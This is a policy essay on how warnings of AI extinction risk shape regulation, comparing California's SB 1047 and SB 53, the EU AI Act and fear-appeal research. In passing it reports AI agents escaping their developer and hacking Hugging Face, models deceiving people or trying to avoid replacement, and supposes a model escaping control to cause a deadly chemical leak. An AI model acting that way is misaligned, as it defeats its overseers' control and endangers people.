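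The companies have a great deal to gain. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public when it published *When AI builds itself*. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay read partly as "a positioning statement".

It is less clear that frightening people helps the companies. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the waiting period, but many things could have caused that rise. A warning may also scare off customers and attract regulators. If mentioning extinction helped sell products, the companies would have little reason to mention loss of control so much more often.

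Outsiders cannot observe the companies' motives directly. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, thinks Amodei feels a genuine obligation to describe what he sees coming, but this is an impression from reading Amodei. Amodei admits that a reputation for safety is useful. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, so that those companies will copy it. This is a form of marketing, but it advertises Anthropic's precautions rather than the danger of AI.

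The warning could be true even if the company's motive were purely commercial. The sensible response is to give the company's word less weight and look for evidence from people without the same financial interest.

The idea that AI could endanger humanity is much older than these companies, though they could still exploit the fear of it. Good made human control a condition of his argument in 1965, half a century before OpenAI was founded, and Bostrom was writing about existential risk in 2002.

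People with less to gain than AI companies also worry about existential risk. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, and researchers have resigned from Anthropic over the race to superintelligence. Häggström wants Anthropic to abandon its pursuit of superintelligence, so he is unlikely to be raising the risk to promote the technology.

### Is it a bid for favourable rules?

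A related charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. On this view, warnings of extinction create a demand for regulation, the largest companies help write it, and it burdens their smaller competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules requiring "armies of lawyers" would let the leading companies keep out new competitors. He also asks who would restrain the officials with the power to shut AI down.

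The cost argument is sound but limited. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. Altman had also supported rules requiring developers of the largest models to register, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*.

Both companies reply that they want to spare smaller developers. OpenAI's 2023 essay proposed exempting models below a significant capability threshold from licences and audits, and Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks for lighter rules for companies that aren't at the frontier. Such exemptions protect a start-up making video tools, but not one about to build a model as capable as Claude, the competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear.

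The charge of seeking favourable rules fits Amodei's proposals on China better than his proposals on safety. He wants to block chip exports to China and restrict distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. These measures might preserve the time he wants for safety work, but they would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. His safety proposals, in contrast, would leave companies liable even after they obeyed the rules and would invite states to go further. A company seeking favourable rules would be unlikely to ask for either.

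Altman concedes that some people may have used real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for leaving control of AI to a small group of companies, though he thinks many safety concerns are justified. OpenAI's preference in July for industry-run checks is open to the same suspicion.

The best evidence that the companies are sincere about the risk is what they have given up. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September, it again paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". These pauses came after its own agents escaped, so OpenAI may have had little choice.

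Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei denies that any incident forced the delay. Anthropic spent part of that time fixing more than 18,000 security issues, which also benefits the company. But even a short delay could hurt its competitive position, because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Only Anthropic knows whether it could have started training in November as planned, and therefore how much of the delay was a sacrifice.

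## How do laws turn the risk into a rule?

AI companies write and interpret their own safety thresholds, so they can revise one that becomes inconvenient. Developers that break a law may be penalised, so the law needs a trigger that a company's lawyers can recognise in advance and a court can check afterwards. "Existential risk" makes a poor trigger. A law that fined companies for creating an existential risk would have to be enforced before the catastrophe, because no court would be left afterwards. The state would therefore have to prove the probability of something that has never happened, while the company could call experts who put the chance at one in a billion.

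### What drafters use instead

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the Collingridge dilemma, which makes early rules hard to write. While a technology is new, governments can still change its course but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. Drafters have therefore looked for things they can measure sooner, mainly computing power, named capabilities, deaths and damage.

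Computing power is the easiest measure to check. SB 53, the AI safety law that California adopted in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. If one chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days to reach the threshold. A developer can do this calculation before training begins. But computing power is only a proxy for danger, and as training becomes more efficient, developers may be able to build equally dangerous models with less of it.

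A named capability is closer to the danger but harder to measure. An early draft of SB 1047, the Californian bill that preceded SB 53, used the term "hazardous capability". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a model had this capability if someone could use it to cause a disaster, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without it. Testers might give two groups the same planning task and let only one use the model. They would still have to decide how large a difference was significant, and they couldn't run the test until the model existed.

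SB 53 uses numbers of deaths and sums of damage to specify how bad a possible outcome must be for a developer to have to plan for it. The law applies even if no such harm has occurred, though people can easily misread these figures as a condition that must be met first. Computing power determines which models the law covers, and a developer's revenue determines how many duties the developer has.

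California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's technology department to recommend yearly updates to the definitions that determine which developers the law covers. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition covers them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Business groups wanted similar clarity in the law's protection for employees who report a "specific and substantial danger". They called it too subjective and asked for a "brightline threshold".

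### Systemic risk and loss of control in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets a precise threshold for models but defines harm very broadly. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes the definition in full. A systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, though the definition doesn't mention a number of deaths. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for instance from one model to the thousands of products that other companies build on it.

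By default, the Act treats a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and the 10,000 chips would reach it in less than 12 days. Regulators can also consider other measures, such as the number of registered users, and a scientific panel can alert them to a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

Loss of control appears in Recital 110, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles. The recital repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control" and the G7 code's wording on models that copy themselves, and it attributes these concerns to "international approaches". Wording from non-binding texts therefore entered a binding law, but a recital only helps courts interpret the law and doesn't create duties.

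The term "systemic risk" is broad enough to allow very different priorities. Uuk and colleagues screened 1,781 academic documents, selected 86 and sorted the risks they found into 13 categories. "Control" and "irreversible change" come close to existential risk, while other categories include discrimination, pollution and harm to animals. They described the literature without assessing how plausible each risk was, so their list doesn't show what a regulator would enforce.

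The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, is more selective. It singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A developer that follows the code has to assess the risk of losing control of its model even if it considers the idea of extinction absurd.

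### The American definitions

The central term in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is "critical harm". It covers mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covers mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model that, with limited human oversight, does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity also count. The bill doesn't define how many casualties are "mass".

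SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk" instead, and gives a number. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
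- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Other states have followed California. Illinois's SB 315 has a definition that is "virtually identical" to those of California and New York, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. New York's RAISE Act had different provisions when legislators passed it in 2025, but they later amended it. The states also share thresholds for developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out that a company covered in California or New York will almost certainly be covered in Illinois too. Copying makes compliance simpler, but it also means that any gap in California's definition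 now exists in New York and Illinois.

### One incident under six definitions

Suppose a model escapes its developer's control, takes over a chemical plant's software and causes a leak. Sixty people die, and the damage comes to $400 million.

Under SB 53, this counts as a catastrophic risk that has materialised, because 60 deaths exceed the threshold of 50. The damage is well below the $1 billion threshold, but the law requires only one of the two to be met. The result should be the same under the amended New York law and the Illinois law.

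SB 1047 would have left room for argument. The damage falls short of $500 million, so the case would depend on whether 60 deaths are "mass casualties". Escaping control wouldn't be enough by itself, so a lawyer would also have to show that the model had attacked critical infrastructure or done something that would be a crime for a person, or that the harm was of comparable severity.

In the EU, 60 deaths would clearly be a negative effect on public safety. Whether the risk could spread at scale is harder to judge, but it probably could if hundreds of other plants used the same model and the same thing could happen there. Under the Code of Practice, the incident would be a loss of control regardless of how many people had died.

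| Text | Harm | Models covered | Does the incident count? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | General-purpose; over 10²⁵ operations by default | Probably | In force; duties for these models since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Loss of control, among four named risks | Those with systemic risk | Yes | Voluntary; published 2025 |
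| California SB 1047 | Mass casualties or $500 million | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Unclear | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Over 10²⁶ operations | Yes | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Virtually identical to SB 53 | Materially identical to SB 53 | Yes | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
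| Illinois SB 315 | Virtually identical to SB 53 | Materially identical to SB 53 | Yes | Signed July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

If the leak had killed 40 people and seriously injured nobody else, it would have fallen below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. The developer would still have had to report it, because the law defines a "critical safety incident" to include any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. This lower threshold for reporting partly makes up for the high threshold for catastrophic risk.

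### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 and SB 53 come closest to a controlled comparison among these laws. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both, and they dealt with the same companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Central term | "Critical harm" | "Catastrophic risk" |
| Loss of control | Not a separate category | Named in the definition and the findings |
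| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut models down | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
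| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, the developer of a model trained with $200 million of computing power could have owed up to $20 million for a first violation that caused a death and up to $60 million for a later one, plus damages. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. The deaths in the chemical plant would not in themselves be a violation of SB 53. The state could fine the developer only for a failure such as not reporting the leak, making a misleading statement or ignoring its own framework.

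SB 53 became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for the fuller set of duties from $100 million to $500 million. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the result the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

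The bill changed more than the campaigners did. SB 53's sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, whose *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) describes the signing as the end of a "multi-year campaign" that these groups led with Wiener. The registered supporters included trade unions, parents' groups and two organisations that exist to prevent extinction, the Future of Life Institute and the Existential Risk Observatory, even though the law never uses the word "extinction".

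Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Anthropic endorsed SB 53 more warmly, praising its use of disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts" and noting that the law would formalise practices it already followed. Several industry associations still opposed SB 53 or demanded amendments.

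### The governor's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted that the danger was serious and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he objected to the bill's method. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove equally dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to basic functions and lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

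In a press release after the veto, Wiener noted that the governor faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He also rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked evidence, on the grounds that leading AI researchers had helped to write it.

Newsom then appointed a group of experts to study the question. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised SB 1047, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, called the group's report "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively" and wrote that the new law built on it. He also stressed the lack of a comprehensive federal policy.

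These explanations only partly explain why Newsom changed his mind. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, and it exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from many of its duties. Business groups opposed it with Newsom's own argument, warning that a small company could build a dangerous model. If the focus on size had been his main objection to the earlier bill, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The lighter duties, the experts' backing and the company support may have mattered more.

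### Did the wording make the difference?

The comparison can't show whether naming extinction helps or hurts a bill, because neither bill names it. It also gives little support to the idea that milder language got SB 53 signed. SB 53's term, "catastrophic risk", is at least as alarming as SB 1047's "critical harm". In SB 53's findings, the opening passage that explains why the law is needed, legislators warn of "loss of control", and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade their developers. SB 1047 imposed heavier duties but didn't list loss of control as a separate kind of harm.

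The extinction warning also reached the legislators who considered SB 53. The Assembly committee's briefing discusses experiments in which models deceived people or tried to avoid replacement, then quotes the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. The warning evidently didn't prevent the bill from passing. But the briefing dates from 11 September 2025, after legislators had settled the bill's definitions, so it can't show that the warning shaped those definitions.

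Newsom's and Anthropic's statements about the two bills suggest that they were responding to the substance of the bills rather than the wording. Both discussed what the law would require of developers, and neither asked for a gentler description of the danger. But public explanations can be selective, and a governor who thought SB 1047 sounded like science fiction might have preferred to criticise its thresholds. Separating the influence of the wording from that of the duties would require comparing bills that differ in only one of them.

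Illinois legislators kept California's definition but restored some of the duties that California had dropped. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists a requirement for annual independent audits and describes the bill's sponsorship as "broadly bipartisan". According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53 allows 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the technology distributor Carahsoft. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, the bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, spoke of acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

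Almost the same wording therefore accompanied lighter duties in one state and heavier ones in another, which suggests that the definition doesn't determine how strict a law can be. Illinois also had a different governor and acted nearly a year later, when developers were already complying with California's law, so the audits may simply have been easier to accept.

### What countable harm leaves out

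SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths puts an industrial accident in the same category as human extinction, and the maximum penalty for failing to report either is the same. The definition doesn't require developers to spend more on preventing the larger disaster. A developer could write a framework that covers cyberattacks thoroughly but has only a paragraph on losing control of a superhuman system.

The "single incident" requirement excludes harms that accumulate. A model could contribute to a hundred separate accidents that each killed ten people without any of them reaching the threshold. The definition fits Kasirzadeh's slow route to catastrophe even less well. Most of the damage in her scenario, such as propaganda and surveillance, isn't a death, a serious injury or a loss of property, and SB 53 also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

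SB 53 may also fail to cover a route to extinction that nobody has imagined. It applies to "foreseeable and material" risks, and its three kinds of incident describe dangers that experts had already identified by 2025. The phrase "evading the control" of a developer is broad enough to include some surprises, but it might not include a system that obediently helped its owner seize permanent power.

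The EU's definition handles gradual harm better because it covers society as a whole. Uuk and colleagues observe that systemic risks tend to be cumulative rather than sudden, citing Kasirzadeh's scenario as an example. But a company would find it much harder to predict when it had done enough to protect "society as a whole" than to count deaths. The Act uses computing power to limit which developers face that uncertainty. Bills in Britain and the US Congress would target superintelligence directly.

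Defenders of the American laws can reply that the numbers matter less than what developers must do. On this view, a model that could kill everyone would first acquire abilities that could kill 51 people, and tests for the smaller disaster should detect them. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess such abilities and how they manage the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use. They must also send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must report some warning signs even when nobody gets hurt. One is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

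This reply is convincing for loss of control, where deception or self-replication would probably come before a catastrophe. It is much weaker for the slow erosion of democracy, which no test of a single model would reveal. Even for loss of control, the deception rule has gaps. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so SB 53 would probably require a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe, both of which lawyers could dispute.

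Detecting a warning sign also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Under SB 53, developers choose their own thresholds, and the state can't order them to stop training when a model crosses one. The state may not even learn that it happened. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits should help, because an outsider will check whether a developer follows its framework.

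Federal rules could eventually replace parts of the state laws. California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, and Illinois can do so for risk mitigation and audits as well, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Starting in January 2027, California's emergency office must produce an annual report on critical safety incidents. The report will combine the incidents and remove identifying details, so the public may learn that a model evaded its developer's control but not whose model it was.

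## By what routes could naming the risk help or hinder policy?

Since neither Californian bill named extinction, another way to judge the word's effect is to set out the steps by which it might change what a government does and look for evidence of each. Much of that evidence comes from other fields, such as health campaigns and climate change, and applies imperfectly to AI.

### Getting onto the agenda

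*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, explains why governments take up some subjects and ignore others. Kingdon described three "streams" that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they ought to fix. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. The political stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. When the three streams meet, a "policy window" opens briefly, and someone with a proposal ready can get it adopted.

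A warning of extinction can help persuade officials that AI is a problem for government, but a rule also requires a workable proposal and politicians who see an advantage in adopting it before attention moves elsewhere. In Britain in 2023, the extinction statement helped define the problem, the existing taskforce offered the start of a policy, and Sunak's wish for international influence gave him a political reason to act, but the opportunity passed without a law.

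Attention can fade quickly. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described a public that had "moved on" from the warnings of 2023 to using AI for work and school. This was an impression, not a measurement. The Hugging Face attack revived the subject four months later.

### Private worries and public silence

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A legislator who fears AI may keep quiet because she expects her colleagues to laugh, while they keep quiet for the same reason.

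Suppose ten legislators worry that AI could cause human extinction. The first will speak out alone, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten eventually speak. But if the second legislator also waits for two colleagues, only the first ever speaks, although all ten are just as worried. A public statement could break this deadlock by showing everyone at once who agrees. It would have to name extinction, since vaguer wording wouldn't show who shares that fear.

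Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, describes a similar silence in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. At a dinner with an elected official, the other guests dared to say only that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a worry about superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years. Soares also writes that members of Congress privately praised the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but none would endorse it publicly. Fear of ridicule could explain the difference, but so could fear of donors or politeness towards an author. Soares also mentions the suspicion that officials tell supporters what they want to hear.

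### Treating AI as a matter of security

Calling AI an existential threat may shift responsibility for it from officials who promote industry to officials who deal with war and terrorism. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this process securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker presents something as a threat to survival, an audience accepts the claim, and the government then takes measures that ordinary politics wouldn't allow. For AI, those measures might include inspecting data centres or halting a training run within hours. Soares offers slight evidence that security officials are receptive. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise, but the two authors chose whom to ask.

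Securitisation can also do harm. A government that has declared an emergency may bypass the legislature and classify what it learns, so that outside researchers can't find its mistakes. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of fissile material and made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. Secrecy about bomb designs has an obvious justification, but secrecy about AI could also hide evidence that a model is escaping control. A security agency might even decide that it is safest to own the most powerful AI itself. If that gave a few officials permanent power that nobody could check, it would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

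### Does the remedy fit the danger?

Naming the worst outcome could make clear how strong a remedy needs to be. Lawmakers who believe a system might kill everyone have reason to want the power to stop it, as well as fines. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, gave a related reason for writing about extinction rather than catastrophe in general, which is that they considered human survival a relatively concrete and widely shared goal that helps to focus discussion. But they went on to examine 29 research directions, so agreement on the danger still left them with many possible responses.

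Soares thinks that proposing a mild remedy can undermine a serious warning. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to be more explicit about extinction and to demand regulations "with teeth". After the veto, a friend who had helped to write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a young industry. He cites JD Vance, who said that regulation would entrench existing technology companies. Soares asks why people who really thought everyone would die would propose annual reports. He concedes that the evidence fits both his explanation and his friend's. He also describes the bill as more or less a requirement for annual safety reports, which is unfair because it included rules on shutdown and release.

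### Fear without a remedy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into taking a recommended action. *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some of these messages fail. In this model, people first judge how severe a danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious, they consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). People who answer yes to both try to control the danger. The rest try to control their fear instead, by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or resenting the speaker. For example, a reader who accepts that AI could kill her children but thinks no treaty could stop it may stop reading about the subject.

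Psychologists have pooled many experiments on fear appeals, mostly about health. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when they came with high-efficacy messages, which convince people that they can reduce the threat, and provoked the most defensive reactions when efficacy was low. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants. The table gives effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations.

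| Comparison | Effect (*d*) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fear appeal against a weaker message or none | 0.29 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| The same, when the message included an efficacy statement | 0.43 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| The same, without an efficacy statement | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| The same, when recommending a one-off action | 0.43 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| The same, when recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
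| High against moderate fear | −0.05 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Effect of response-efficacy statements on attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.28, 0.34 and 0.26 | Witte and Allen |
| Effect of self-efficacy statements on the same three | 0.23, 0.35 and 0.25 | Witte and Allen |

The last two rows use conversions from *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022). If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.29 means the average person who saw the fear appeal was more persuaded than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. With an efficacy statement, the figure rises to about 67 per cent.

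These results count against the strongest version of the worry. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals backfired, even when the message offered no remedy. This is compatible with the defensive reactions Witte and Allen described, because a message can persuade people on average and still antagonise some of them. Fear beyond a moderate level added nothing, which suggests that "extinction" might persuade no better than "catastrophe". But the comparison between moderate and high fear used only 21 samples, and its confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

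Across 158 comparisons, Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals worked better when they gave evidence that the remedy was effective, but telling people they were capable of carrying it out made no detectable difference. If this applies to AI, a campaigner should spend more time explaining how inspectors could enforce a treaty than how easy it is to email a member of parliament.

The evidence on fear appeals may not apply to AI policy, because most of the experiments recommended actions a person could take alone, such as getting vaccinated or using a condom. People can't protect themselves from a superintelligence individually. The remedies need governments to act together, and experts dispute whether they would work. Fear appeals were also less effective for repeated actions, and campaigning for a law takes sustained effort. None of the experiments measured whether a legislature passed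 a law.

### Disbelief, and the climate experiments

Naming extinction could also discredit the speaker. A listener may think of a film about killer robots, decide that the speaker is gullible or has an agenda, and dismiss their sensible proposal for testing models. Critch and Krueger noted that sensational media reports had deterred some academics from studying existential risk. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) questions the speakers' motives, asking why people should listen to wealthy futurists who discount climate change because they are already planning colonies on Mars.

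Experiments on climate change gave this worry some early support. In the first experiment in Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon* (2011), half of 97 Berkeley undergraduates read a news article that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the others read one that ended with possible solutions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. Students who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming. *Apocalypse Soon* proposes that dire warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, so they protect that belief by denying the problem.

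Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes a second experiment, in which 45 people online unscrambled sentences meant to strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world, such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" or "Often, justice will not prevail". Dire messages without solutions increased scepticism among people with a strong belief in a just world, but dire messages with solutions reduced it.

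These samples were very small. A simple comparison of two groups of 22 or 23 people has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.85 or larger, nearly three times the average in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), Feinberg, Willer and their co-authors called the original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people.

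Larger studies have found that the best message depends on what researchers want people to do. In a study of 59,000 people in 63 countries, dire messages did most to increase willingness to share climate information on social media, raising it by 12 per cent (Anthropocene Magazine, *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences*, 2024). But in a test of 17 approaches on 31,324 US residents, positive messages did more to encourage collective action (The Stanford Daily, *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds*, 2026). *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations.

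The analogy with AI fails in an important way, because someone can reject an apocalyptic climate forecast and still accept the temperature record. With AI, the apocalyptic outcome is the claim that campaigners want people to accept, and there is no record of past extinctions caused by AI to support it.

### Party loyalty

A warning can become partisan if politicians from one party adopt it and the other party's supporters come to associate it with their opponents. Legislators who rely on those supporters then lose votes by agreeing with it. American climate politics is the usual example. Yet Voelkel and colleagues found that climate messages persuaded supporters of both parties to a similar degree, which suggests that the division depends more on who delivers a message than on its wording.

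Naming existential risk from AI hasn't yet produced a clear party divide. Republicans and Democrats in California endorsed the Asilomar principles, and both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed the 2025 superintelligence statement. These endorsements committed people to little, so a binding rule would be a harder test of bipartisan support.

### A prize to race for

A campaigner who explains why superintelligence could kill everyone has to describe how powerful it would be. An official may then reason that a machine able to defeat humanity could also defeat a rival country, and propose building it before the rival does.

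In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, and the United States eventually built the bomb. This was consistent with the letter's request for faster research, but it shows that a government can respond to a warning about a dangerous technology by trying to build it.

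A higher estimate of the risk may not discourage officials from racing to build superintelligence. Suppose an official is certain that China will build it and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, no matter who builds it. The official would then think that racing adds nothing to the risk and might prevent defeat in the other 90 per cent of cases. The argument is the same at 30 per cent. It changes only if the official believes that racing makes disaster more likely or that some agreement could stop both countries.

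When asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue and Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Some of Soares's friends took this as a sign that Vance intended to race China, but Soares was encouraged that Vance was taking the danger seriously.

### The nuclear ban treaty

Supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons tried to stop security experts from dominating the debate. At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, doctors, relief workers and survivors described what a nuclear explosion does to people and why no country could treat the wounded. Governments without nuclear weapons could speak about this with as much authority as those that had them. They took the subject to the UN, where the nuclear powers had no veto over the negotiations, and in July 2017, 122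 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021.

The humanitarian framing helped produce a binding rule, the fourth step of policy uptake. But every nuclear-armed country stayed out of the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty. An AI treaty that followed the same path might bind a hundred countries but leave out the United States and China, where the leading developers are.

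The ban's supporters also had evidence from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Much of their testimony concerned the effects of a single bomb rather than human extinction, which nobody can testify about from experience. AI also brings in revenue and has peaceful uses in almost every country, so governments would give up more by restricting it than most of the treaty's members gave up by renouncing weapons they didn't have.

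### Telling the routes apart

Several of these routes could operate at once, but each would leave different evidence.

| Route | What one would observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Hearings increase after a warning, and officials take up a proposal that already existed | Hearings were already planned |
| Common knowledge | Officials go public after colleagues do, without changing their private views | Endorsements are unrelated to what colleagues say |
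| Security | Security officials take over and enforce limits on AI | They take over but only speed up development |
| Clear remedy | Lawmakers strengthen a draft and cite the scale of the danger | They cite extinction but choose the same mild duties |
| Disbelief | The same proposal loses support when its author mentions extinction | Support for it stays the same |
| Fear without a remedy | People avoid the subject, but less so when a message explains a workable remedy | Adding a remedy makes no difference |
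| Partisan division | Support splits by party after one party's leaders adopt the warning | The split existed before they spoke |
| Emergency powers | Governments invoke survival to withhold evidence or bypass legislatures | Oversight and publication increase |
| Race | Officials cite the power of superintelligence to justify larger budgets | They cite it when proposing mutual limits |

### Say it plainly, or begin nearer home?

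Soares advises people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often". He argues that listeners notice when speakers are ashamed of their views and treat those views accordingly. A speaker who presents extinction as an obvious, serious threat can point out that Nobel laureates and company heads share the concern. Soares recommends candor but accepts that arrogance can provoke a backlash. He also thinks vague warnings do harm, because they distract from the main problem and make people suspect that the speaker is hiding something.

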